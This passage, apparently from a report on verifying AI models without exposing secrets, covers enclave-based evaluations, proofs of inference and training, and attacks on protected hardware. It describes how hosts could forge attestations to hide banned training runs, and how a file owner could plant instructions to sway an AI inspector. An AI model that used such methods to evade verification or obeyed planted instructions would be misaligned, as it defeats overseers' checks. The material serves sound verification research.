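An enclave also guards against accidents, such as questions being logged and later ending up in training data. The trials are better evidence that enclaves protect against such accidents than that they protect against a company determined to cheat. Google's secrets were safer than the evaluators' because the weights never left its cloud.

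The 2024 pilot was stronger on this point because Microsoft ran the cloud but supplied neither the model nor the questions. Trask and colleagues' account of the pilot adds that anyone could run the service that verifies attestations, though users then have to trust whoever runs it. An evaluator could run its own service. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a working prototype for Intel and Nvidia hardware with separately verifiable "roots of trust", the starting points that all the other checks depend on.

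Moving the test to another company's cloud would remove the conflict of interest, but the model's owner would have to send the weights outside its own buildings. The cloud company would also have physical access to the machines, which makes some attacks on enclaves much easier.

### Speed and size

Trask and colleagues say the enclave adds less than 5 percent computing overhead. They took this figure from a technical blog post about the H100 that Nvidia published in 2023, and did not measure it themselves.

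Newer hardware can lose more speed. Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, measured losses of 13 to 22 percent on Nvidia's B300 when an ordinary language model was writing text. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the loss reached 25 percent. The GPU calculates at full speed, but it has to exchange encrypted data with the main processor, and this link has not sped up as much as GPUs have. The same software lost about 10 percent of its speed on a slower Nvidia chip and about 26 percent on the B300.

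Tinfoil (2026), another enclave company, found that almost all public measurements covered a single GPU of the H100's generation. It found none for the next generation before publishing its own.

Even a 25 percent loss of speed would only lengthen a three-hour test to four hours, so the slowdown is unlikely to stop anyone from running an evaluation inside protected hardware.

Model size is a bigger problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is small enough to fit on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such GPUs. Trask and colleagues say their next step is to use clusters of many protected machines. After the 2024 pilot, they warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster could leak information about the model.

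### Proving which model passed

Even after a model passes an evaluation, customers can't tell whether it is the one answering their questions. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants in a research workshop thought it was technically feasible and commercially useful to prove which version of a model is running.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built a system in which an enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement linking the result to the hashes of the model and the test. The company later serves the model from another enclave, which checks the model's hash against the public record and signs every reply. A customer who received a harmful answer could then prove that the audited model had produced it.

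Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU. They tested the public model Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, so the trial involved no secrets.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 |
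| No enclave, GPU | $0.12 | 202 |

By Schnabl and colleagues' figures, using the enclave cost about 48 times as much as using a GPU. Their summary gives a ratio of 21.7, but that compares the GPU with ordinary processor cores outside an enclave. Most of the increase came from not using a GPU, and the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. At 1.84 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours. The researchers expected a GPU enclave to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and later measurements on Nvidia's chips suggest that it could be far lower.

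Limited memory also required compressing the model's weights to four bits each. The compressed model scored 51.4 percent on a general knowledge test, while the fuller version on the GPU scored 58.9 percent. The system can prove that a company made the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two behave alike, so a customer who uses the full model would be relying on a test of a slightly different one.

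Amazon supplies both the cloud and the protected hardware for Nitro, so users can't rely on a second company refusing to collude. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, which would make the result harder to fake. But it would also put the weights and questions in more places, and breaking one enclave would be enough to expose them.

### An AI inspector that answers true or false

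Some checks need judgment, such as deciding whether a company's program does what the company claims. A human inspector would have to read the code and would remember some of it. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* discusses using a trusted AI model in a sealed environment, instead of a human, as the go-between.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype in which the owner of the files keeps them on its own computer and passes them to an AI inspector on request. The outside party sends questions to the inspector, and a filter blocks any reply except "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The owner limits the number of questions, typically to about 40 per session. Each answer carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits.

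Rowstron argues that this limit makes it infeasible to extract a 256-bit encryption key. That is true of one session, but four sessions could in principle reveal the whole key. The owner would therefore have to keep count across sessions, including those of customers who might be working together.

The owner can cheat too, by hiding instructions to the inspector in the files, such as a comment telling it to ignore errors. Rowstron makes this leave evidence rather than trying to block it. The owner must commit to a hash of every file before the inspection starts, and both the owner and the inspector sign a running record of their exchanges. The outside party can't read that record unless the owner agrees or a court orders it, so it mainly deters owners who fear a lawsuit.

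Rowstron tried the system on 21 published research projects with public code. It found that the code matched the accompanying paper's description in 18 projects, partly matched in two and did not match in one. When Rowstron paired each project's code with a paper chosen at random from the other projects, the system correctly rejected all 21 pairings. A random paper is easy to reject, but the system also caught a subtler mismatch in Rowstron's own project, where an early draft described a limit on questions that the code did not yet contain.

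Its other judgments were less stable. Three questions were only about the code: whether it was complete and tested, whether it was of production quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. Changing the paper should not have affected these answers, but 18 of the 63 (29 percent) changed. Rowstron puts the share at less than 20 percent, which is correct only if the total includes the questions about the paper.

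In one case the inspector judged a project complete, but a second AI tool with full access found that the project's source files were empty skeletons. The second tool agreed with the inspector on every question about the papers. It was not an independent check, however, because it ran on a model from the same Gemini family and Rowstron had given it the inspector's verdicts.

The inspections were real and took 20 to 85 minutes per project, but Rowstron simulated the enclave and its attestation because his computer lacked the necessary hardware. The inspector also sent file contents to a Gemini model on Google's servers. A smaller model could run entirely inside an enclave, though it would probably make worse judgments.

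### Searching private training data

EleutherAI and OpenMined tried a simpler way to examine secret files. An evaluator wanted to know whether a private set of more than 200,000 training documents included texts about three fairly harmless biological agents, which stood in for dangerous pathogens. The evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on made-up data. EleutherAI reviewed the program, ran it on the real documents, checked the results and released only a summary.

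| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

The search for influenza missed 43 percent of the relevant documents. EleutherAI could calculate this because it already knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit, perhaps nobody would know how many the search had missed, and an evaluator who saw only a summary could mistake a poor search for a clean dataset. EleutherAI therefore advises evaluators to measure how well a search works before they send it.

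This arrangement protected the data but not the evaluator's methods, since EleutherAI read the search program. The evaluator also had to trust EleutherAI to run the program on the promised data and report the results honestly, a problem EleutherAI left to future work. Running the search in an enclave could prove which program ran on which files, but not that the company had trained its model on those files.

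### Access to a model's internals

Many of the tests evaluators most want to run need a model's internal values as well as its answers. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial of such tests in an enclave. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight protected Nvidia H200 GPUs. The think tank used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK institute that copies out a model's internal values as it runs. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave.

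The enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7 percent in ordinary use and by 33.4 percent with the tool attached. The post also gives running times, apparently for a different model.

| How the model ran | Without enclave | With enclave | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| One operation at a time | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| One operation at a time, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

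The middle row explains most of the slowdown. A GPU normally records the hundreds of operations needed for each token and replays them on a single instruction. The tool can't copy values out of a replay, so the main processor must issue the operations one at a time, and each instruction crosses the slow encrypted link. Issuing them singly made the model about three and a half times slower even without an enclave. With the enclave, an inspected run took nearly five times as long as an ordinary unprotected one. McCann-Sayles and Verma think inspecting only some layers this way would recover part of the lost speed.

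The trial shows that an enclave can run a very large model while allowing deep inspection of it, at least on eight GPUs. Controlling what data the inspector takes out is harder, because enough of the model's internal values could help someone reconstruct its weights. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, Pour Demain has also demonstrated a system that restricts and monitors exported data, but their figures cover only speed.

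Other work in this area is still at the design stage. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examined how outsiders could safely study a model's internals. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would give evaluators useful measurements but never the raw weights, along with a controlled exit that limits how much data can leave. It also describes three ways to divide trust between the parties. According to the proposal, the enclaves are ready for use, but someone still has to build and test the interface.

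## Attacks on protected hardware and what they imply

An enclave can keep a test secret only if its chip withstands attacks by whoever controls the machine. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that cheap homemade devices could defeat nearly all the server enclaves then on sale. Each device is an interposer, a small circuit board that can monitor or redirect the encrypted data passing between the processor and the memory.

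Intel's SGX enclaves protect a single program, while its TDX enclaves protect a virtual machine, a whole computer simulated in software. AMD's SEV-SNP also protects virtual machines. KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the first device, Battering RAM. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap, which SecurityWeek covered in *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The team then extended WireTap to servers with newer memory, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe in *TEE.fail*.

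| Attack | Products affected | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory | Intel and AMD: outside the threat model |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A key that signs attestations | Intel: outside the threat model |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | On Intel, a key that vouches for attestations; on AMD, a program's signing key | Intel and AMD: outside the threat model |

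All three attacks require brief physical access to the server. KU Leuven says that maintenance staff or a government agency could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an account in which TEE.fail takes three minutes, although the attacker must also control the server's operating system. The machine's owner could meet that condition, but most intruders could not.

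TEE.fail works because these chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same scrambled text, so an observer can recognize a value without decrypting it. Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server design protects up to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that no update to current processors can change the encryption, so a full repair requires new chips.

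A threat model lists the attackers a product should resist. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type fall outside Intel's threat model, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no fix. But AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists patches from December 2025 for another physical attack that was also out of scope, which exploited a flaw in firmware that AMD could update.

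The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research, but this is weak reassurance because a successful attack may leave no trace.

### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a stolen secret

A stolen attestation key can harm people who have not yet sent anything to an enclave, whereas other secrets stolen from an enclave harm the people who put them there.

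A thief with the signing key can use an ordinary computer with no enclave to produce an attestation that passes all of a careful user's checks. The thief can also put their own encryption key in the attestation. The user then encrypts the model's weights or the test questions with that key and sends them to the thief.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the Intel key from a machine whose status was fully trusted and up to date. They showed that a dishonest operator could use the key against BuilderNet, which assembles blocks for the Ethereum blockchain and processes millions of dollars a month. The operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of other users without detection.

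The TEE.fail researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation without breaking into a GPU. They presented a genuine report from a protected GPU in another computer as their own, then ran the work without protection. The account Schneier quotes says that TEE.fail defeats the protections of all three chipmakers, but it defeats Nvidia's only indirectly. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* says that Nvidia acknowledged the issue and was reportedly preparing a statement.

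A cloud provider with these chips could therefore defeat an enclave alone, without the collusion by the manufacturer that Trask and colleagues thought necessary.

### Attacks that need only software

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) broke SEV-SNP without touching the hardware. When an AMD server starts, a security processor fills in a table that controls access to each part of the memory. An operator who controls the server's startup firmware can keep those entries from reaching the table, while the chip still reports that protection is on. The operator can then read and change the enclave's memory and forge its attestations.

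AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, so this attack was in scope. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, AMD published its guidance in April 2026 and has patched three generations of chips. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a second attack that makes the same security processor write values the attacker chooses.

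Other attacks infer secret data without reading the protected memory. They use side channels, which are signals that depend on that data, such as timing or patterns of memory use. An enclave hides the contents of its memory, but the host computer still manages that memory and can observe which parts the enclave uses.

In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used such patterns to reconstruct what people typed to a language model inside Intel TDX. Before a model can process a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each word or part of a word in a table. The host can see which places in the table the program reads, which reveals the words. The reconstructed prompts were on average 91.5 percent similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2 percent for Gemma 3. They note that protecting the GPU doesn't help, because the lookup happens on the main processor. They warned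 Intel and several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in November 2025.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says developers can prevent the leak by writing the software inside the enclave differently. Hornetz and colleagues did this with a tokenizer whose memory pattern looks the same for every prompt, and found the loss of speed acceptable.

Fixing the tokenizer leaves other patterns in place. To save time, some programs skip the parts of a model that a given word does not activate. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) monitored which weights such a program used inside TDX and recovered both prompts and answers almost perfectly, scoring above 0.95 on a measure of text overlap where 1 is an exact match. The monitoring slowed the model by only 3.7 to 7.2 percent, so a user might not notice it. The attack applies to models that run on ordinary processors and use this shortcut,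 and the attacker needs a copy of the base model's weights.

Weights can also leak through side channels. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted weights by observing encrypted memory.

Outside researchers have studied Nvidia's protection less, partly because much of the design is secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) examined the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The main processor and the GPU encrypt the contents of their messages but leave some accompanying information readable, and large transfers take noticeably longer than small ones. An observer could use these signals to infer when the GPU is active and how much data it receives. Gu and colleagues did not recover any prompts or weights, and they reported their findings to Nvidia. They also stress that the GPU depends on the processor's enclave, so breaking that enclave undermines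 the protection of both.

*PAGE404* (2026) describes an attack that distinguishes different AI and computing jobs with about 90 percent accuracy on another Nvidia chip, the GH200. It does not show that the attack works when the chip's confidential mode is on. A verifier could use similar signals to check what a data center is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests this idea using the power consumption of an Nvidia H200.

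### The same attack in three settings

TEE.fail may be a tolerable risk for a company that rents an enclave from a neutral cloud provider. The provider has little use for the company's secrets and would lose customers if it stole them. A rogue employee would have to avoid cameras and colleagues, find the right server and take control of its operating system. An outsider could extract a key from a chip at home, but would then have to divert the company's connection to a fake enclave. The main exception is a government that can order the provider to cooperate.

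The risk is greater when a developer hosts the evaluation of its own model, as Google did in the 2026 Gemini trials. The developer has a motive to read the questions, controls the building and the host software, and has the weights that the attack by Jo and colleagues requires. If it forged an attestation, it could also run the test on a safer model than the one it sells.

But several employees would probably have to take part, and any of them could expose the fraud. An enclave also makes cheating harder to excuse. Evaluators can limit the damage by using new questions for each test.

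Suppose two rival states agree not to train AI models above a certain size, and each relies on attestations from the other's data centers. The state hosting a data center commands its guards, can order its staff to keep quiet, and has years to prepare. It may also have influence over the chip's manufacturer. The rival should therefore expect attacks that the manufacturer excludes from its threat model to be among the first the host tries.

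A host that forges attestations could hide a training run that the agreement bans and build the model while its rival holds back, whereas a successful attack in the neutral cloud exposes some of a customer's data. Each stolen key identifies one processor, so a rival that checks for duplicates would notice if a thousand servers used the same key. But the host could repeat the attack on each server. If the attack really takes three minutes per server, one team could get through 1,250 servers, enough for 10,000 GPUs at eight per server, in about 63 hours.

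### Are the flaws fixable?

In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) weighs these problems for international agreements. Z wrote the analysis as a participant in the fellowship of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The institute published it, but it does not necessarily represent the institute's views.

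Gloria Z is fairly optimistic about enclaves because businesses already want them. Apple, Google and WhatsApp are using them to build AI services whose operators can't read users' messages. A treaty body could reuse the same checks to confirm that a data center runs approved software, without reading anyone's data. Gloria Z accepts that current enclaves are "unacceptably vulnerable" in a treaty setting, and that keys are relatively easy to extract from the memory connection there, but concludes that the security problems are "numerous and fixable".

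The evidence that these flaws can be fixed is better for software than for hardware. AMD patched Fabricked, and Google's review of TDX notes that earlier reviews by Google, Microsoft and Intel had found several vulnerabilities. But one of Intel's fixes, a defense against attackers who interrupt an enclave after every instruction to watch its progress, made matters worse. *TDXploit* describes a way around it that follows the instructions with more than 99.99 percent accuracy, better than attackers had managed without the defense. The memory encryption is harder still to fix, because even if a new chip were perfect, the old ones would remain in data centers.

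Gloria Z worries most about the manufacturers. Whoever can certify a chip's keys can create valid attestations without having the chip, and outsiders can't inspect how the manufacturer made the chip or its keys. Open chip designs would help with inspection. Another proposal is to derive each key from tiny random differences between chips, so that the manufacturer doesn't have to create and install the key.

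An accurate attestation would also leave a gap because it covers only one enclave, and the host could run a second, undeclared job outside it. Gloria Z considers a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the host diverted 1 percent of that capacity, it would have 10¹⁷ operations per second and would reach 10²⁴ operations, a limit in the institute's proposed treaty, in about 116 days.

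### Guards, seals and better keys

The usual defense against physical attacks is to keep servers in guarded buildings. A user can then accept attestations only from a known location, or only from listed processors, so a key stolen from any other chip is useless. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing both checks, but give no results from attempts to defeat them. Neither check helps if the attacker owns the building, so rival states would need guards or cameras that both trust.

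Tamper-evident seals could show that someone had opened a server. They would have to cover the whole machine, because the chip itself may show no sign of an attack. A treaty inspector who found a broken seal would know to distrust the server's past reports, but by the time an evaluator found one, the test questions would already have been stolen.

Requiring attestations from several manufacturers protects against one dishonest company or a flaw in one company's hardware. Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on manufacturers from one country. However, chips from different manufacturers can share a weakness. TEE.fail reads memory on both Intel and AMD servers. Before AMD's patch, an attacker could have combined it with Fabricked to forge attestations from both companies.

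Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. They would not have stopped TEE.fail, because the researchers stole the longer-lasting key that Intel's system uses to approve new attestation keys. Intel could revoke that key, but only after learning of the theft.

Most defenses with published test results target software attacks, and the results are mixed. The redesigned tokenizer worked against the leak it was meant to stop. AMD's newest chips hide encrypted memory from the host's software, but Chuang and colleagues still read it from the hardware. Rowstron suggested making an AI inspector take the same time over every answer, such as 20 minutes, so that its timing reveals nothing, but did not build this into the prototype. Neither Chuang and colleagues nor Gloria Z describes a trial of guards, seals or the use of multiple manufacturers against an attacker who owns the building.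 This is why some treaty designs avoid relying on a chip that both sides must trust.

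## Proofs that disclose only a verdict: nuclear warheads and neural networks

Under a treaty that limits nuclear warheads, inspectors must confirm that an object presented for dismantling is a real warhead, because a country could otherwise hand over fakes and keep its weapons. A neutron image could confirm this, but it would also show the inspectors how the warhead is built.

Engineers have tried to solve this with information barriers, closed devices that measure the object, analyze the data automatically and display only "valid" or "invalid". The host, the country that owns the warhead, may suspect that a device built by the inspector secretly stores the image, while the inspector may suspect that a device built by the host approves anything. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports that a version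 both sides can trust has proved difficult to build.

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in *Nature* a check that never records the secret image. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and strikes a row of detectors that count them. Dense parts of the object block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form an image. But before the inspection, the host privately preloads each detector with as many counts as the genuine object will block.

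| Detector | Preload | Through genuine warhead | Total | Through fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a thick part | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,150 |
| Behind a thin part | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Beside the object | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The inspector sees only the totals. A genuine warhead gives 1,000 everywhere, which the inspector could have predicted without visiting, so the readings reveal nothing about the design.

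The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. Neutron counts vary by roughly the square root of their average, so a total of 1,000 should vary by about 32. If the host could preload exactly 700 every time, the total would vary by only about 17, the square root of the 300 neutrons from the beam. An inspector who saw many repeats could then work out the 300. The host avoids this by preloading with neutrons too, so the preload varies in the same way.

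### Why the inspector assigns the detectors

A cheating host could preload the detectors to suit the fake. If the first detector were preloaded with 550 counts, the fake in the table would also give 1,000.

To prevent this, the protocol uses a reference warhead that the inspector has good reason to believe is real, such as one taken from a deployed missile of the inspector's choice. The host brings a set of preloaded detectors for each object, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object. With one reference and one fake, a host who prepares a different set for each has a one-in-two chance that both sets end up behind the intended objects. If the sets are swapped, the first detector reads 1,150 behind the fake and 850 behind the reference. These readings expose the fraud and also reveal something about the real warhead, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

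With ten objects, including the reference, the host's best way to cheat is to make the other nine fakes and prepare nine detector sets to match them. The fraud succeeds if the one honest set is randomly assigned to the reference, a one in ten chance. Philippe and colleagues calculate that if a mismatched object also passes 10 percent of the time, the host has a 19 percent chance of escaping detection. Repeating the inspection with new detectors and a new random assignment would reduce that to about 3.6 percent.

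### The 2016 experiment

Philippe and colleagues tested the central idea at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Their detectors were glass tubes of gel containing droplets of superheated liquid. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, so the bubbles record the count without electronics that someone could tamper with. The researchers used arrangements of two-inch aluminum and steel cubes in place of warheads and aimed for about 1,200 bubbles in each of seven detectors.

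The matching object gave readings consistent with chance. Three fakes were unmistakable: a mirror image of the reference, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. A fourth fake had aluminum in place of one steel cube. About one genuine object in 77 would produce readings at least as uneven as this fake's, so an inspector strict enough to reject the fake would reject those genuine objects too.

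The experiment used one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Every test used preloads that suited the reference, so the protection from random assignment has been calculated but not tested.

Catching subtler fakes would take more bubbles, which would also make the host's preload errors easier to see. In the experiment, these errors were up to 2 percent, and random variation of about 3 percent hid them. With a hundred times as many bubbles, the variation would fall to about 0.3 percent, and the errors could then show up as a faint pattern related to the object's shape.

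Differences between genuine warheads of the same type would cause a similar problem. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), which simulates a related method using slower neutrons, lists this variation among the questions still to study.

### Proving which model gave an answer

An enclave can sign a model's replies so that customers know which model wrote them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) proposes to prove the same thing with cryptography alone. The company publishes a hash that commits it to one set of weights. With a reply, it sends a proof that those weights produced the reply from the user's prompt. The user can check the proof against the hash without needing the weights.

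The check has to be much quicker than running the model again. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, and mathematicians have long known a shortcut for checking such work. Suppose a company states that table A times table B equals table C. The checker picks a random column of numbers, r, and tests whether

C × r = A × (B × r)

An incorrect C almost always fails the test. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, repeating the multiplication takes a billion steps, while the test takes three million. Modern proof systems apply more elaborate random tests to committed numbers, so the checker doesn't need the tables.

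These tests require exact arithmetic, but computers normally run models with rounded numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. When every result is rounded to three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Most proof systems therefore work with a version of the model that uses only whole numbers.

The converted model behaves slightly differently from the original. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) converted the open model Qwen2.5-32B and found that it chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. Converted versions of two newer Qwen models lost at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The company has to give customers the converted model so that the proof applies to the model they use.

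Solberg also gives figures for FlashProve, the system Anthropic announced in November 2026. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the conversion by proving replies from models as companies normally run them, but Song has timed this mainly on small models. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) handled a model with 70 billion weights by proving only a sample of the calculation. The table also includes results from *Jolt Atlas* (2026) and *ZKTorch* (2025). The figures for zkGPT come from *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), and those for zkLLM from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

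| System | Model and number of weights | Work proved | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion | One pass | 388 s | 183 kB | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 117 million | One pass | Under 25 s | 101 kB | Yes |
| ZKTorch (2025) | GPT-2, 117 million | One pass | 599 s | Not given | Yes |
| Jolt Atlas (February 2026) | nanoGPT, 250,000 | One pass | 14 s | Not given | Yes |
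| Seal, Then Sample (September 2026) | Llama 2, 70 billion | 5 of 163 pieces | 1,259 s | 4.3 MiB | No |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | About 220 s | 18.8 MB per request | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next (November 2026) | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | One test run | 450 s | 8 MiB | Designed to; proof of secrecy unfinished |

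The hardware ranged from a laptop to data-center GPUs, so the times can't be used to rank the systems. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token, so its proofs take much less computation than its total size suggests.

Even so, progress has been fast. *TopLoc* (2025) estimated that proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days. In February 2026, Pal and colleagues still described the best proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model. By November, Sable took 41 to 50 times as long as running its converted model. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times.

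That is a heavy burden for a service with millions of users, but not for an evaluation. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. At that rate, proofs for a 500-question test would cost about $32 and take 13 hours on one GPU, though they would fill about 70 gigabytes.

### What the proofs still leak or leave out

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals numbers calculated from the weights, and a verifier who collected enough proofs could solve for the weights. Solberg estimates about 19,000 would be enough. The system as built is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

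FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. By default, each proof checks a single token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. If the company cuts a reply short, the shortened version still passes.

Proving requests together saves time. Lim and Yong proved 12 in 182 seconds, and proving them separately would have taken 6.5 times as long. But without zero knowledge, a shared proof can let customers see one another's prompts. In Sable, everyone who checks a batch can learn the prompts in it.

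The size of a proof can also reveal information about a model. *NanoZK* (2026) describes proofs of 3.2 to 3.7 kilobytes for each part of a model, whatever the model's dimensions, so their size doesn't reveal those dimensions.

In all of these systems, the company sees the evaluator's questions because it needs them to produce the proof. An enclave is designed to hide both the questions and the weights, and it takes much less computation, but both sides have to trust the chip.

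### Cheaper checks and what they give up

A company can commit to every stage of a calculation and then prove only a few stages that the verifier selects. In their test with Llama 2, Lim and Yong divided the calculation into 163 stages and proved the first, the last and three random ones in between. If a single intermediate stage is false, one check has a 3 in 161 chance of catching it, or about 1.9 percent. It takes 37 independent checks of the same fault to raise that chance to 50 percent and 160 to raise it to 95 percent.

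The company must not be able to influence which pieces it has to prove. If the software derives the selection from the company's own commitment, the company can try different false commitments until it finds one for which the false piece isn't selected. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore want the verifier or a public source of random numbers to choose the pieces after the company has committed.

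*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes an even faster method. The company commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals those along one randomly chosen path through the network. The user checks them in about 12 milliseconds. But the company also has to send the weights on that path, so every check discloses part of the model.

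*TOPLOC* stores fingerprints of a model's internal values in only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the developers' tests, the fingerprints detected every change of prompt or numerical precision, without false alarms. The verifier has to run the model to compare fingerprints, so the method cannot check a model whose weights the verifier isn't allowed to have.

The method in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights with the company. While the company runs or fine-tunes a model, it records hashes of the intermediate values. A customer later selects some parts of the work, and an enclave on the company's side repeats them and reports whether the results match the company's records. Only a small part of the model has to fit in the enclave at once. The customer has to trust the enclave and can miss a fault in the parts they didn't select.

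### Proving how a company trained a model

Training is much harder to prove than a single reply, because it repeats a more complicated calculation many thousands of times. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a design in June 2026 for checking even the largest training runs. They estimate that it would increase the cost of training by 2 to 10 percent, that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, and that designing and installing special verification chips would take six to ten years.

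Before training starts, the company publishes one hash covering its training data, the initial weights and a secret description of the method. At every training step, it publishes hashes of intermediate values from each layer. A device the auditor controls hashes the traffic between the company's machines. Without this independent record, the company could invent consistent hashes for a training run that never happened.

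The auditor then picks a step and some values at random. The company repeats that step and proves in zero knowledge that the selected values are correct and match both sets of hashes. The auditor learns the approximate size of the model and its number of layers, but not the weights, the data or the rest of the design.

A check of 4,605 randomly selected values has about a one in 10²⁰ chance of missing a change that affects 1 percent of all the values. But if the change affects only one value in 10,000, a sample of that size misses it 63 percent of the time. Nobody has established how small a change could still help someone cheat.

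Some kinds of cheating would be easier to catch. If a company secretly trained on twice as much data as it declared, half of its steps would use undeclared examples, and seven random checks would have a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one.

The proof system does not exist yet. Its design requires repeatable training because the company must be able to reproduce each step exactly. The researchers measured only the slowdown this causes, which was 1.6 to 8.2 percent on a model with seven billion weights. They estimated the other costs, including about $326,000 for the proofs in a $100 million training run, and warn that the proving speed they assumed may be optimistic.

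Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the stage of training that computes how to change each weight. Nobody has done this in zero knowledge for a full language model with the arithmetic that GPUs use, and a fundamental obstacle would force a redesign. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or models that use only some of their weights for each token. Hardware faults are another difficulty, because a large run may have hundreds of random errors, and one such error looks the same as deliberate tampering.

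Experiments so far have been much smaller. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, which took about 250 seconds to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives proving times for training models of up to 13 billion weights, but these are sums of times from tests of individual operations on artificial data. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, a funding request for research on proofs of training, describes building prototypes as future work.

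Some treaty designers have plans that don't depend on these proofs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats such proofs as a "tentative plan B", to use if they mature.

### Publishing only the hashes of answers

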